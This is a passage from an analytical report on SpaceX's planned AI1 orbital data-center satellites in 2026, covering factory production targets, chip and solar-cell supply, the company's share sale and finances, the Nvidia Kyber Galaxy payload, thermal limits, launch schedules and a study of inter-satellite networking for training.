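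The two versions of the target require very different numbers of satellites. A gigawatt takes 6,667 satellites at AI1's peak power of 150 kilowatts, or 8,333 at its average of 120. To reach a rate of one gigawatt a year in December 2027 alone, SpaceX would have to make 560 to 690 satellites that month. If production started in July 2027 and rose steadily to that rate by the end of the year, SpaceX would have made about 1,700 to 2,100 satellites in total, less than a third of Cooke's figure.

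Musk's wording also leaves it unclear whether he was counting finished satellites or launched ones. If he meant finished satellites, the factory could reach the target while many were still waiting for launch. Launching one gigawatt of satellites a year would take nearly three Starship flights a week, even if each flight carried 100 tons and AI1 had the low mass SpaceX gives for it.

### Compared with Starlink

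SpaceX's Redmond factory made an average of about 70 Starlink satellites a week from December 2025 to April 2026, according to the S-1 (GeekWire, 2026). This is probably the best available guide to how fast SpaceX can make satellites.

| | Starlink, early 2026 | AI1, counted at 150 kW | AI1, counted at 120 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites a year | 3,640 | 6,667 | 8,333 |
| Satellites a week | 70 | 128 | 160 |
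| Satellites a day | 10 | 18 | 23 |
| Time between satellites | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 19 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

Gigasat would therefore have to make about twice as many satellites as Redmond does, and an AI1 is much bigger than a Starlink satellite. Even if every satellite from Redmond had been a Starlink V3, with 250 square meters of panels, Gigasat would need to produce four to six times as much panel area. Most of Redmond's satellites were probably smaller, since SpaceX had not yet put V3 into service.

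Testing will take up a lot of space and power. If each satellite spent 30 days in the factory, between 550 and 690 would be there at any time. The ground tests SpaceX plans for the computing hardware would add to the space and power needed. A gigawatt of chips would pass through the factory each year, so testing each payload for a week would mean running about 19 megawatts of chips at all times. Testing each one for a month would take 83 megawatts, enough for a fairly large data center on the ground, and the factory would also need equipment to cool the chips.

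Amazon's satellite factory in Kirkland, Washington, gives some reason to think SpaceX could increase production quickly. GeekWire reports that Rajeev Badyal, an Amazon executive, said the factory could make "tens of satellites a week," up from one a month just over a year earlier. That is probably still well below the 128 a week that Gigasat would need.

SpaceX's schedule is much shorter. The Starmind page on SpaceX's website says the factory should enable the company to produce and deploy thousands of AI satellites "starting as soon as late 2027." If production starts then, SpaceX would have at most a few months to get from the first satellite to 18 a day. The S-1 gives a more cautious schedule, with no deployment before 2028, so SpaceX could reach the target in 2027 only by storing the satellites it makes.

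Tom's Hardware considers a 2027 start credible because making solar arrays, wiring and satellite bodies is largely conventional work. The argument is reasonable for a few early satellites, but it leaves out the compute module and the liquid cooling, which SpaceX has never mass-produced for use in space. It seems possible that Bastrop will produce a first AI1 by the end of 2027, but very unlikely that it will reach a rate of a gigawatt a year by then.

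### How large a fleet the factory could sustain

Suppose SpaceX did reach the target and then held production steady. The number of satellites in orbit would rise until as many wore out each year as the factory made:

satellites in orbit = satellites launched per year × working life in years

With a five-year life, 6,667 satellites a year would sustain a fleet of about 33,000. At 150 kilowatts each, that is 5 gigawatts.

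The useful computing power would be lower. At AI1's average power, 33,000 satellites would provide 4 gigawatts. If they also lost 9 percent of their computing power each year, as Forethought assumes, a fleet with an even mix of ages would retain about 80 percent of its original capacity, or 3.2 gigawatts. By comparison, Eastmoney reported that Musk said on the October call he was fairly confident SpaceX would add 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027 alone.

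By the same formula, sustaining the million satellites in SpaceX's license application would take 200,000 replacements a year, or about 550 a day. That is 30 times the factory's first target of 6,667 a year and about 55 times Redmond's output. At the first target rate, the fleet would never come close to a million, however long the factory ran.

SpaceX would need fewer replacements if its satellites lasted longer. With a ten-year lifespan, the same factory could sustain a fleet of 67,000, and a fleet of a million would need 100,000 replacements a year. But some satellites would be running ten-year-old chips, while competitors on the ground could replace theirs with newer, more efficient ones.

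### What SpaceX had built by December 2026

Much of the construction in Bastrop is for Starlink, so it is weak evidence of progress on AI1. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2022) describes an original building of 606,000 square feet at the Starlink plant. A later record from the department covers a 500,000-square-foot project there, with a completion date of February 2026. Together they come to about 1.1 million square feet, the size The Real Deal (2026) gave for the plant in March. The Real Deal also reported that further construction could bring the plant to about 1.6 million square feet and mentioned a semiconductor grant, but its report and the state records all predate Musk's presentation of AI1.

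The solar cell factory is much better evidence. *SpaceX well into building out 1M sf Bastrop solar cell factory* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the factory, due south of the Starlink plant, was "deep into construction" by mid-May. SpaceX had filed permits for 1.1 million square feet. Bloomberg obtained county filings that describe two floors, each able to make 5 gigawatts of cells a year (*SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin*, 2026).

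In June, Musk said the solar facilities were under construction and SpaceX was about to break ground on the AI satellite building. Cooke's June article places the ingot and wafer plant next to the cell factory and the satellite building along FM 1209. It also reports that Musk expected the buildings to operate "at some reasonable volume" by the end of 2027, which is much less specific than the target of one gigawatt a year.

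SpaceX held its October earnings call at the Starlink plant. Andrea Williams, SpaceX's head of investor relations, called the site the future production base for Starmind, according to Eastmoney's translation. As far as public reports show, SpaceX had no working production line for AI satellites by early December.

The expanded Starlink plant and the cell factory total roughly 2.7 million square feet, about a quarter of the 11 million. More than half of the 2.7 million is for Starlink.

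### Enough solar cells, but enough chips?

The cell factory is far bigger than the first target requires. Manufacturers rate solar cells in test light of 1,000 watts per square meter, which is weaker than sunlight in orbit. An array that produces 150 kilowatts in orbit would therefore have a ground rating of about 110 kilowatts, so 8,333 AI1 satellites would need just over 0.9 gigawatts of cells. At full output, the factory could supply cells for more than 10 gigawatts of AI satellites a year, the rate Musk wants to reach by the end of 2028.

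Tesla North's *SpaceX Files Permits for Giant Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026) reports that some of the cells would go into the next generation of Starlink satellites. But Starlink could use only a small part of them. If SpaceX made 3,640 V3 satellites a year in Redmond, each with a 50-kilowatt array, they would need less than 2 percent of the factory's planned output. So the factory makes sense only if SpaceX expects to build many AI satellites, or to use or sell many solar cells on the ground. The filings describe planned capacity, though, and SpaceX could equip one floor first and see how many cells it needs.

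The world's solar industry makes well over 500 gigawatts of panels a year, so even without its own factory, SpaceX would need less than 0.2 percent of world output to reach its first target. At 100 gigawatts of satellites a year, it would need a little over 90 gigawatts of cells, which is less than a fifth of world output. It would not need more cells than the industry makes now until it reached around a terawatt a year.

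Chips are a bigger problem. If each AI1 carries 72 processor packages, the number in one rack, a gigawatt of satellites would need between 480,000 and 600,000 packages. On the October call, Musk said SpaceX could bring about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips online each month in its data centers on the ground. The first target would use about two and a half to three months of that supply.

SpaceX could probably get that many chips, but it would have to be willing to put them in orbit instead of installing them on the ground. Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen said on SpaceX's August call that new computing capacity on the ground was paying for itself in less than a year.

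The later targets are harder to meet. Ten gigawatts a year would take 4.8 to 6 million chips, at least twice what SpaceX would install on the ground in a year at its October pace. On the August call, Musk said memory chips were the limiting factor for AI and that their output was growing by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, the world would make about 1.7 times as much memory in 2029 as in 2026, while Musk wants production of AI satellites to grow a hundredfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029. SpaceX could get enough memory for a while by outbidding other buyers, but not enough to reach 100 gigawatts a year.

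By October, Musk was saying that power and cooling held back AI more than chips did. If he is right, SpaceX has a better reason to put chips in orbit, but it would have to buy the first ones because Terafab can't supply them. The project was only breaking ground in December, and SpaceX doesn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2028, according to Graves (2026) in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance*.

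## June to October 2026: the share sale and what SpaceX has told investors

SpaceX raised a record amount in its share sale the same week it showed AI1. On 5 June Musk spoke to 3,500 investors at J.P. Morgan's headquarters, according to Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies (SPCX) Fireside chat summary* (2026). The AI1 video followed on 8 June. SpaceX set its share price on 11 June, and trading began the next day.

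SpaceX wanted to raise about $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. It sold 555.6 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion and valuing the company at $1.77 trillion, Fortune (2026) reports. The banks that handled the sale also used their full option to buy another 83.3 million shares. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reports selling 638,888,888 shares in total and raising about $85.7 billion after costs. The previous record for an initial public offering was Saudi Aramco's $25.6 billion in 2019. Musk kept 82 percent of the votes, according to The Daily Record's *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026), so the new shareholders can't make him drop the orbital plan.

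The video gave buyers a much faster schedule than the S-1, which had no AI satellites before 2028. Executives gave investors a third schedule at private presentations, where two attendees said the plan was for a "preliminary demonstration" by the end of 2027, according to *SpaceX plans to launch a demonstration of space AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026). A demonstration could be a single satellite, whereas Musk's target for the same date, a rate of one gigawatt a year, would require at least 550 a month.

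### How much of the price depended on orbit

Analysts disagreed widely about what SpaceX was worth. In March, *SpaceX Initiation Report* (Granda, 2026), a study for the research firm PitchBook, estimated $1.4 trillion. Morningstar, another investment research firm, put the company at about $780 billion, or roughly $60 a share, less than half the valuation in the sale. The shares closed at $125.33 on 4 August, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), which made the company worth about $1.6 trillion, still more than either estimate.

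It's hard to say how much of any of these figures was for orbital computing. The gap of about $1 trillion between Morningstar's estimate and the sale price doesn't measure that amount, because Starlink, Grok and Starship were also hard to value.

The main argument for a high valuation is that SpaceX will grow extremely fast. In its S-1, SpaceX wrote that AI infrastructure in space could use the "virtually limitless power of the Sun," and that its businesses together would bring an "unprecedented expansion in the global economy." Musk said on the August earnings call that SpaceX had projected before the sale that its revenue would reach $1 trillion in 2031, and that it now expected this in 2030. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $12.5 billion, so buyers paid about 70 times annualized revenue.

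By Musk's estimates, SpaceX could get most of the way to $1 trillion without any satellites. In August he guessed that each watt of Nvidia's Rubin chips would earn $30 to $50, apparently per year. At that rate, $1 trillion would take 20 to 33 gigawatts. By October he expected SpaceX to have about 13 gigawatts on the ground by the end of 2027, with power and cooling for considerably more. Orbital computing would then matter mostly for growth in the 2030s, or if construction on the ground stalled.

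However, Musk's guess looks high compared with what SpaceX earns now. In the third quarter, its revenue from AI products and computing capacity ran at about $28 billion a year. Its capacity was between the 1.4 gigawatts it had at mid-year and the 3 it hopes to have by year-end, so it earned between $9 and $20 per watt a year, including revenue from software. At those rates, earning $1 trillion a year would take 50 to 110 gigawatts, and SpaceX might well need data centers in orbit to reach that. But each satellite would also earn less than Musk's guess implies, so launching one would be harder to justify.

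The share price peaked at $211 within days of the sale, then lost about half its value by early August as investors worried about spending on AI, Fortune (2026) reports. Premarket prices in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) imply that it closed at about $132 on 4 December, just below the $135 that buyers paid in June.

### What executives said on the earnings calls

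In SpaceX's transcript of the August call, AI satellites take up only a few sentences. Musk said they were not "some sort of far-future, distant thing," that the first launches would be in 2027, and that SpaceX would use the same computer design on the ground. He later talked about building solar panels and radiators on the Moon. Nobody mentioned AI1 or Gigasat by name, even though the executives were speaking from Bastrop. Musk also didn't repeat the target of a gigawatt a year.

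Eight analysts asked questions, mostly about data centers on the ground, Starlink and Starship, and none asked about AI satellites. John Godyn of Citigroup came closest when he asked about the capital needed for projects "like Terafab." Musk and chief financial officer Bret Johnsen answered with the general outlook for spending and revenue and didn't mention Terafab.

On the October call, Musk's opening remarks covered Starship, Starlink and the ground data centers but not AI satellites, according to the Chinese translation in 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, said SpaceX would begin launching Starmind satellites in 2027, along with a new generation of satellites for mobile phones. So the date for the first launch did not change between August and October. This target is much easier to meet than the one in the June video, since a single AI1 in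 orbit by the end of 2027 would be enough.

Over the same period, Musk raised his forecast for SpaceX's data centers on the ground. In August he expected the company to have closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, and in October he said he would be surprised by anything less than 13. He also planned to add 20 gigawatts of power, cooling and related equipment during 2027 so that these would not delay the chips.

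If SpaceX can add 20 gigawatts of power on the ground in a year, it has no urgent need to go to orbit for it, which weakens the argument that AI has to move to space because the Earth is short of power. Musk said in October that power, cooling and infrastructure now limited AI more than chips did, which supports the argument, but he also said SpaceX could install them far faster than any other company. In August he had called data centers on the ground "a trivial problem" compared with reusable rockets. Musk could reply that the easy sites will eventually run out, and that SpaceX has to start on the satellites years before then.

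### Where the money goes

SpaceX reports its finances in three segments, and none of them is for orbital computing. The table gives the figures for the first half of 2026.

| Segment | Main activities | Capital spending | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Launches, Starship | $2.2 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| Connectivity | Starlink | $2.7 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| AI | Data centers, Grok, X | $23.6 billion | −$3.7 billion |

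AI accounted for 83 percent of the capital spending. Johnsen said in August that the AI spending for the second quarter, about $15.8 billion, supported "AI compute infrastructure." The other $2.5 billion or so paid for Starship, launch sites, satellite production and ground stations. He didn't say which group includes Gigasat or the development of AI1.

If SpaceX counts Gigasat as satellite production, the factory can't have cost much by the end of June. The Space and Connectivity segments together spent $4.9 billion in six months, which also covered launch pads and all the new Starlink satellites. Connectivity's spending barely rose between the first quarter and the second, from $1.33 billion to $1.37 billion, although SpaceX was well into building the solar cell factory in Bastrop by mid-May. SpaceX could instead have counted the factory under its AI segment, where even a billion dollars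 would be hard to notice.

Starship is the largest expense that clearly helps the orbital plan. The Space segment spent $2 billion on research and development in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, and SpaceX attributes the increase to Starship. But SpaceX also needs the rocket for Starlink and NASA's Moon landings, so this spending doesn't measure its commitment to AI1.

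Spending has risen sharply since then. In August Johnsen told analysts to expect spending in the third and fourth quarters to be similar to the second. Third-quarter spending was in line with that, at $19.6 billion, but in October he forecast $35–40 billion for the fourth, according to Boucher's *SpaceX Q3 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026) links the increase to computing capacity for the AI business. The forecast would bring total spending for 2026 to $83–88 billion, about as much as the share sale raised.

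Before the October results, analysts expected SpaceX's capital spending to keep growing, reaching $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Some of that money could pay for AI satellites if the first ones work. But with that much debt, SpaceX would be less able to fund a project that takes years to pay off, especially if the price of computing on the ground fell in the meantime.

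### The ground business

AI revenue almost tripled between the second quarter and the third, from $2.56 billion to $7.56 billion, and passed Starlink's $5.25 billion. All of it came from operations on the ground, since no AI1 has flown. About $7.02 billion was for what SpaceX calls AI solutions and infrastructure. 金融界 attributes the growth to new cloud contracts, wider use of Grok, and the purchase of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion. The remaining $540 million or so was presumably advertising on X. The segment, which SpaceX has renamed "Super Intelligence," made an operating profit of $431 million, after a loss of $1.26 billion the quarter before.

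SpaceX rents out computing capacity under cloud contracts to customers including Google and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The contracts it signed in the second quarter give customers access to its Colossus and Colossus II sites in the Memphis area, and were worth $14.1 billion in sales that customers can't cancel. In the first weeks of the third quarter, SpaceX added contracts worth another $6.7 billion over six months starting in October.

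SpaceX's capacity on the ground grew from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 in June 2026. In October Musk raised the forecast for the end of the year from just over 2 gigawatts to between 2.5 and 3. If he is right, SpaceX will have added 1.1 to 1.6 gigawatts in six months. To add as much in orbit, it would have to launch 9,000 to 13,000 AI1 satellites at their average power, roughly as many satellites as there are in the whole Starlink constellation.

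Some of this capacity is for training, which AI1 would do badly. Musk said SpaceX would finish a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units by mid-2027. But he expects to use only about 10 percent of the company's computing to train Grok. The rest would go to inference or to customers, so there should be plenty of work that suits a single rack in orbit.

SpaceX disclosed no customer commitments to buy orbital capacity in its second-quarter results or on the August call. The contracts it described were for the Colossus sites. Google rents capacity on the ground from SpaceX but is testing its own prototype for orbit.

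SpaceX could run Grok on the first satellites itself, so the lack of customers isn't a serious problem yet. But it means nobody outside the company has put a price on computing in orbit. Customers are currently paying for capacity they can use within months, and SpaceX can't offer that from a satellite it hasn't built. Each month that a finished satellite waited for a rocket would also cost SpaceX $300,000 to $500,000 in revenue, because an AI1 would earn $3.6 million to $6 million a year at Musk's figure of $30 to $50 per watt.

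## June to August 2026: the computing payload, from GB300 to Vera Rubin

SpaceX first named the chips for AI1 on 4 August, almost two months after it showed the satellite. In between, Musk raised the satellite's power by a third, which allowed it to carry a newer Nvidia system than the one he had used for comparison in June.

### What SpaceX said about chips in June

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite* reports that, in the June video, Musk compared the payload's power draw to roughly that of one Nvidia GB300 rack, about 140 kilowatts. Musk called the whole design a draft.

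Chief financial officer Bret Johnsen confirmed that Nvidia components would power the first satellites, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz, but that statement did not specify a model. On its Starmind page, SpaceX calls itself "AI chip vendor agnostic" and says the satellite can take compute modules from any provider. So SpaceX never publicly committed to the GB300, though Nvidia was the likely supplier from the start.

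Keeping the design open makes sense for SpaceX because it eventually wants to use its own chips from Terafab, and some potential customers have chips of their own. BASENOR's *Starmind V1 in Data Centers* (2026) lists GB300, Rubin and TPU-class chips (TPUs are Google's AI processors) as options, depending on the customer. The chips can't be changed after launch because nobody can swap a module in orbit, so SpaceX would have to launch new satellites to deliver the "continuous upgrades" to new processors promised on the Starmind page.

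### Inside a GB300 rack

A GB300 NVL72 rack contains 72 graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the AI arithmetic, and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs), which organize the work. They sit in 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Nine more trays hold the switches that connect the GPUs to each other.

Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of very fast memory, which adds up to about 21 terabytes for the whole rack. A model with a trillion parameters takes up between half a terabyte and two terabytes, depending on how precisely it stores each number. That is too much for one GPU, so the rack splits the model among several GPUs that must exchange intermediate results for every word they produce.

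They do this over copper connections called NVLink, which carry 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU and about 130 for the rack. The rack's total is roughly a thousand times what Musk expects AI1's laser links to carry. A rack split between two satellites would therefore run extremely slowly, so it makes sense for SpaceX to put a whole rack on each satellite.

According to Introl's breakdown, the rack weighs about 1.36 tons and draws about 121 kilowatts. Liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs through cold plates, but fans cool some smaller parts, such as drives and network cards. Fans can't cool parts in a vacuum, so SpaceX would have had to redesign the cooling for those parts before launching a GB300.

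Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a better starting point because its trays are entirely liquid-cooled. It has the same number of GPUs and amount of GPU memory as the GB300, but the memory is almost three times as fast. Because memory speed often limits GPUs, each satellite should produce much more text per second. According to Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*, Vera Rubin also has sixth-generation NVLink, with twice the speed per GPU.

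The CPUs are new too. Nvidia (2026) gives the Vera CPU 88 cores and says it finishes some tasks up to 1.8 times as fast as x86 processors, the usual kind in servers. Those tasks include the work of AI agents, which run code and call other programs between model steps. This could matter more in orbit than on the ground, because an agent that runs its code on the satellite avoids a round trip to the ground at every step.

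### The July increase in power

According to Basenor, Musk wrote on X on 16 July that AI1 would average about 160 kilowatts and peak at about 250 with help from its batteries. He explained that GPUs running inference around the clock average about two-thirds of their peak power. Basenor adds that the increase lets AI1 host a Rubin NVL72 rack, which suggests the June version couldn't have run one at full power.

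Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026) gives the same peak power but an average of 175 kilowatts and a wingspan of 75 meters instead of 70. The Starmind page still listed all the June figures in August. The table uses Musk's average.

| | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 120 kW | about 160 kW |
| Peak power | 150 kW | about 250 kW, with batteries |
| Average as a share of peak | 80% | 64% |
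| Satellites per gigawatt, at average power | 8,333 | 6,250 |
| Satellites per gigawatt, at peak power | 6,667 | 4,000 |

The solar array must have grown, because the June array produced only 150 kilowatts. If the panels became longer in proportion to the wingspan, their area would rise from 600 to about 643 square meters. At 250 watts per square meter, they would produce 161 kilowatts. This closely matches Musk's average but leaves almost no power for electrical losses, pumps and lasers, so SpaceX probably also made the panels wider or more efficient.

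Channel Insider's figure of 175 kilowatts might be the array's output, since it matches the output of the larger panels that SpaceX may have assumed in its May letter to the FCC. This is only a guess, and 175 kilowatts is also close to two-thirds of the peak.

The batteries can probably cover the peaks without getting much heavier. They have to deliver about 55 kilowatt-hours to run 160 kilowatts of chips through the longest eclipse. The same energy could cover the 90-kilowatt gap between average and peak power for about 37 minutes, and for nine months of the year there are no eclipses, so none of it has to be held in reserve for them.

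Musk's factory target of a gigawatt a year also looks easier to meet if each satellite is counted at its new peak power. The factory would have to build about 77 satellites a week, down from 128 and close to the rate at which Redmond builds Starlink satellites. But at that pace it would add only 640 megawatts of average computing power a year.

### A bigger load on the radiators

SpaceX has not announced a larger radiator for the extra power. Basenor lists the radiator's area as 110 square meters in a table of specifications from 9 July, a week before Musk's post, so the area may have changed.

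If it hasn't, the radiators would run well above Rubin's coolant limit of about 60 °C. By the radiation law used for the June design, they would reach just under 80 °C at 160 kilowatts, compared with 57 °C at 120. At Channel Insider's average of 175 kilowatts, they would reach 87 °C.

To keep the coolant at 60 °C, AI1 would need about 141 square meters of radiator with a clear view of space, or 170 with Turyshev's 15 percent reduction. At 45 °C, where the chips are more efficient, it would need 174 to 209 square meters. So the radiator probably has to be 30 to 90 percent larger than in June. At 6 kilograms per square meter, that would add roughly 190 to 600 kilograms.

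Heat would also limit how long the peaks could last. If SpaceX builds the 174-square-meter radiator, which holds the coolant at 45 °C at average power, the panels and coolant would warm to 60 °C in roughly four minutes at 250 kilowatts, long before the batteries ran down. The satellite could handle a brief surge of requests this way, but during a busy hour it would have to run closer to average power.

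### Nvidia and SpaceX announce the system

On 4 August SpaceX announced on X that each Starmind satellite would carry Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, according to BASENOR's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026). On that day's earnings call, Musk said of the company's AI computing, "we've decided to build exclusively on NVIDIA," according to SpaceX's transcript. He was discussing data centers on the ground, so the remark doesn't strictly contradict the Starmind page, but it makes a rival's chips on the early satellites look unlikely.

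Musk also said that the satellite's computer would be a "radical simplification" of the normal rack and would cost less, and that SpaceX would therefore use it on the ground too. If it does, SpaceX could run thousands of these computers where technicians can open the ones that fail and find out why. Larger production runs would also lower the cost of each computer. However, ground use wouldn't reveal problems caused by radiation or years in a vacuum.

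Nvidia confirmed the arrangement on 24 August, in a statement mostly about selling Vera CPUs to SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI arm. Nvidia said SpaceXAI's first-generation satellite would use an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 with the same architecture and software as the ground version. A model that runs on SpaceX's Colossus machines should therefore need few changes to run in orbit.

Musk responded on X that SpaceX and Nvidia had "designed a space-optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 system" for launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028." Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* (2026) reproduces the post. Channel Insider reports that he also called the system "simpler, lower cost, denser and lighter" than a traditional rack.

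Nvidia was more cautious than Musk. It wrote that the two companies "are working to adapt" the hardware to orbit, which sounds less finished than his version, and gave no launch date. Its text ends with the usual legal notice that many of the products described are still in development and may change.

Nvidia (2026) had already announced a smaller Rubin product for space, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, in March. It listed six companies that were using its computing platforms for space missions, including Starcloud and Kepler Communications, but not SpaceX.

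### From a rack to half a ton

The companies showed the result on 1 December at Nvidia's conference in Washington. They call it Kyber Galaxy, and it is a modified Vera Rubin NVL72 with a third of the size and weight, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). It still has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*. (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) gives 32 CPUs, which is probably a mistake, since Nvidia's racks have one CPU for every two GPUs.)

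Kyber Galaxy is named after Kyber, Nvidia's design for a later, denser rack on the ground. Lockwood describes the Kyber rack that Nvidia showed in March as two chassis, each with 18 thin sleds, and each sled holds four GPUs and two CPUs. One chassis therefore has room for 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Kyber Galaxy may be based on a single chassis, though Nvidia has not said so.

According to *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026), the weight is roughly half a metric ton and the design has no cables.

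Besides the steel cabinet and the power supplies, a satellite could probably do without most of a rack's networking hardware. SAE Media Group's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* describes the Vera Rubin platform as including network cards, data processing units and Ethernet switches for connecting many racks. Even the older GB300 rack's network cards can send about 58 terabits per second to other racks. AI1's lasers would carry about 1 terabit per second, so nearly all of that capacity would go unused.

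Other parts have to be added or changed:

- The electronics have to tolerate radiation and recover when a cosmic ray flips a bit.
- The materials must not give off gases in a vacuum, because the vapor can settle on lenses and solar cells.
- The whole computer has to survive the shaking of a rocket launch.
- The satellite has to replace the building's power and cooling systems.

Nvidia leaves the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch to its partners, so the half ton presumably excludes the radiators and batteries.

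This settles one doubt about AI1's weight. Half a ton is in the middle of the earlier guesses for a stripped rack, and a two-thirds cut is more than Forethought assumed even in its optimistic case.

But the rest of the satellite has grown. Using mid-range estimates for the weight of each part, the July version would need about 1,340 kilograms of solar array, 850 to 1,020 of radiator and 570 of batteries. The computer brings the total to about 3.3 or 3.4 tons, not counting the frame, thrusters, propellant, lasers and pumps.

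SpaceX could still reach 70 kilowatts per ton by counting the new battery-assisted peak of 250 kilowatts. The satellite would then have to weigh about 3.6 tons, which is tight but plausible. At its average power, the same satellite would provide 45 kilowatts per ton. Satellites providing a gigawatt of average computing power would therefore weigh about 22,300 tons, compared with the 14,300 tons that SpaceX's ratio seemed to imply in June. Basenor reports that each Starship should carry 30 to 50 satellites, but a rocket with a capacity of 100 tons could lift only 27 at 3.6 tons each.

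Wall (2026) reports in *The heart of Starmind* that AI spacecraft other than SpaceX's could also use Kyber Galaxy. Nvidia also offers a smaller version in the class of its four-GPU NVL4 systems. Starcloud or Blue Origin could in principle buy the same computer that SpaceX helped to design. SpaceX's advantage would then have to come from cheaper launches and satellites.

### The date of the first launch

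SpaceX's dates have moved around since the spring, partly because they refer to different things.

| When | What SpaceX or Musk planned |
|---|---|
| May, in the S-1 | Deployment "as early as 2028" |
| June, to investors | First demonstrations by late 2027 |
| July, as reported by Basenor | Prototypes in early 2027, volume production in late 2027 |
| 4 August, on the earnings call | First launches in 2027 |
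| 24 August, in Musk's post | Launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, "significant scale" in 2028 |
| October, on the earnings call | First launches in 2027 |
| December, with Kyber Galaxy | First launch in 2027 |

OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says* treated the August post as an acceleration. The date was earlier than the S-1's, but investors had already heard "late 2027" in June. Quartz, citing Reuters, describes the flights in the June plan as technology tests that would not bring in revenue. A test flight in late 2027 is compatible with a deployment that starts in 2028, so SpaceX's plan may not have changed much.

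It is less clear how the early 2027 prototypes fit the schedule. If they were supposed to be complete AI1 satellites, Musk's August date means a delay of at least six months. But they could be simpler craft that test the panels or radiators without a full rack, and SpaceX could still fly those first. No prototype had flown by early December, and the reports on Kyber Galaxy give only 2027 for its first launch.

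Musk's August schedule makes it even less likely that he will reach his target of a gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, because engineers would have almost no time to learn from the first satellite in orbit before the factory had to build hundreds more. "Significant scale in 2028" is more believable, but it is so vague that a few dozen satellites might satisfy it.

In August SpaceX still had no license for the constellation, and Channel Insider noted that the company had not disclosed a launch mission, the number of satellites on the first flight or a customer for the computing. The license no longer seems to be an obstacle, because *SpaceX Just Got the Green Light to Launch One Million AI Satellites* (Darko, 2026) reported on 3 December that SpaceX had received approval.

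## July and August 2026: studies of networking, radiation and repair

A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would be more than 6,000 separate computers, each about as powerful as one rack on the ground. How much useful work such a fleet could do depends partly on how well the satellites could work together and how many would fail with nobody there to fix them. Several studies from the second half of 2026 cover these questions. The best evidence on radiation comes from an earlier test by Google.

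### Training across 8,000 satellites

In July van Berkel compared a ground data center of 8,000 racks with two hypothetical constellations of 8,000 satellites, with about one rack's worth of computing per satellite. In the first, the satellites fly in a flat grid of 89 by 90, and each has laser links to its four nearest neighbors. In the second, they form a cube with 20 satellites along each edge, and each has six neighbors. In both, the satellites are only a few hundred meters apart.

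He compares the networks by their bisection bandwidth, which is the total amount of data per second that the links between one half of the computers and the other half can carry. If it is low, any job in which all the computers have to share results will run slowly.

Racks on the ground connect through several layers of switches, in an arrangement called a Clos network. Its bisection bandwidth is

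½ × N × W × B

where N is the number of racks, W is the number of links per rack and B is the speed of each link. With 8,000 racks, the number of links across the middle is 4,000 times the number per rack. Van Berkel assumes 72 per rack, which gives 288,000.

Satellites that connect only to their neighbors have far fewer links across the middle:

flat grid: N^(1/2) × B

cube: N^(2/3) × B

For 8,000 satellites, that is about 89 links in the flat grid and 400 in the cube. Van Berkel also connects opposite edges of each constellation, which doubles both numbers. The lasers are also slower than cables on the ground, because he assumes they run at the speed of current Starlink links.

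| | Ground | Flat grid | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links across the middle | 288,000 | 179 | 800 |
| Speed per link, gigabits per second | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| Bisection bandwidth, terabytes per second | 28,800 | 2.2 | 10 |
| Training speed, exaflops | 2,000 | 1.1 | 5 |

(An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The training speeds in orbit follow from van Berkel's other figures.)

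In his model of training, every rack holds a full copy of the AI model and processes a different part of each batch of text. After each batch, all 8,000 racks must average their corrections to keep the copies identical. For a model with a trillion parameters and a batch of a million tokens, the racks do about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses the middle of the network. The cube can carry only 10 terabytes per second, so its chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

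Training would therefore be about 400 times slower in the cube than on the ground, and about 1,800 times slower in the flat grid. A training run that takes three months on the ground would take about a century in the cube. Van Berkel calls his model crude and claims only a slowdown of two to three orders of magnitude.

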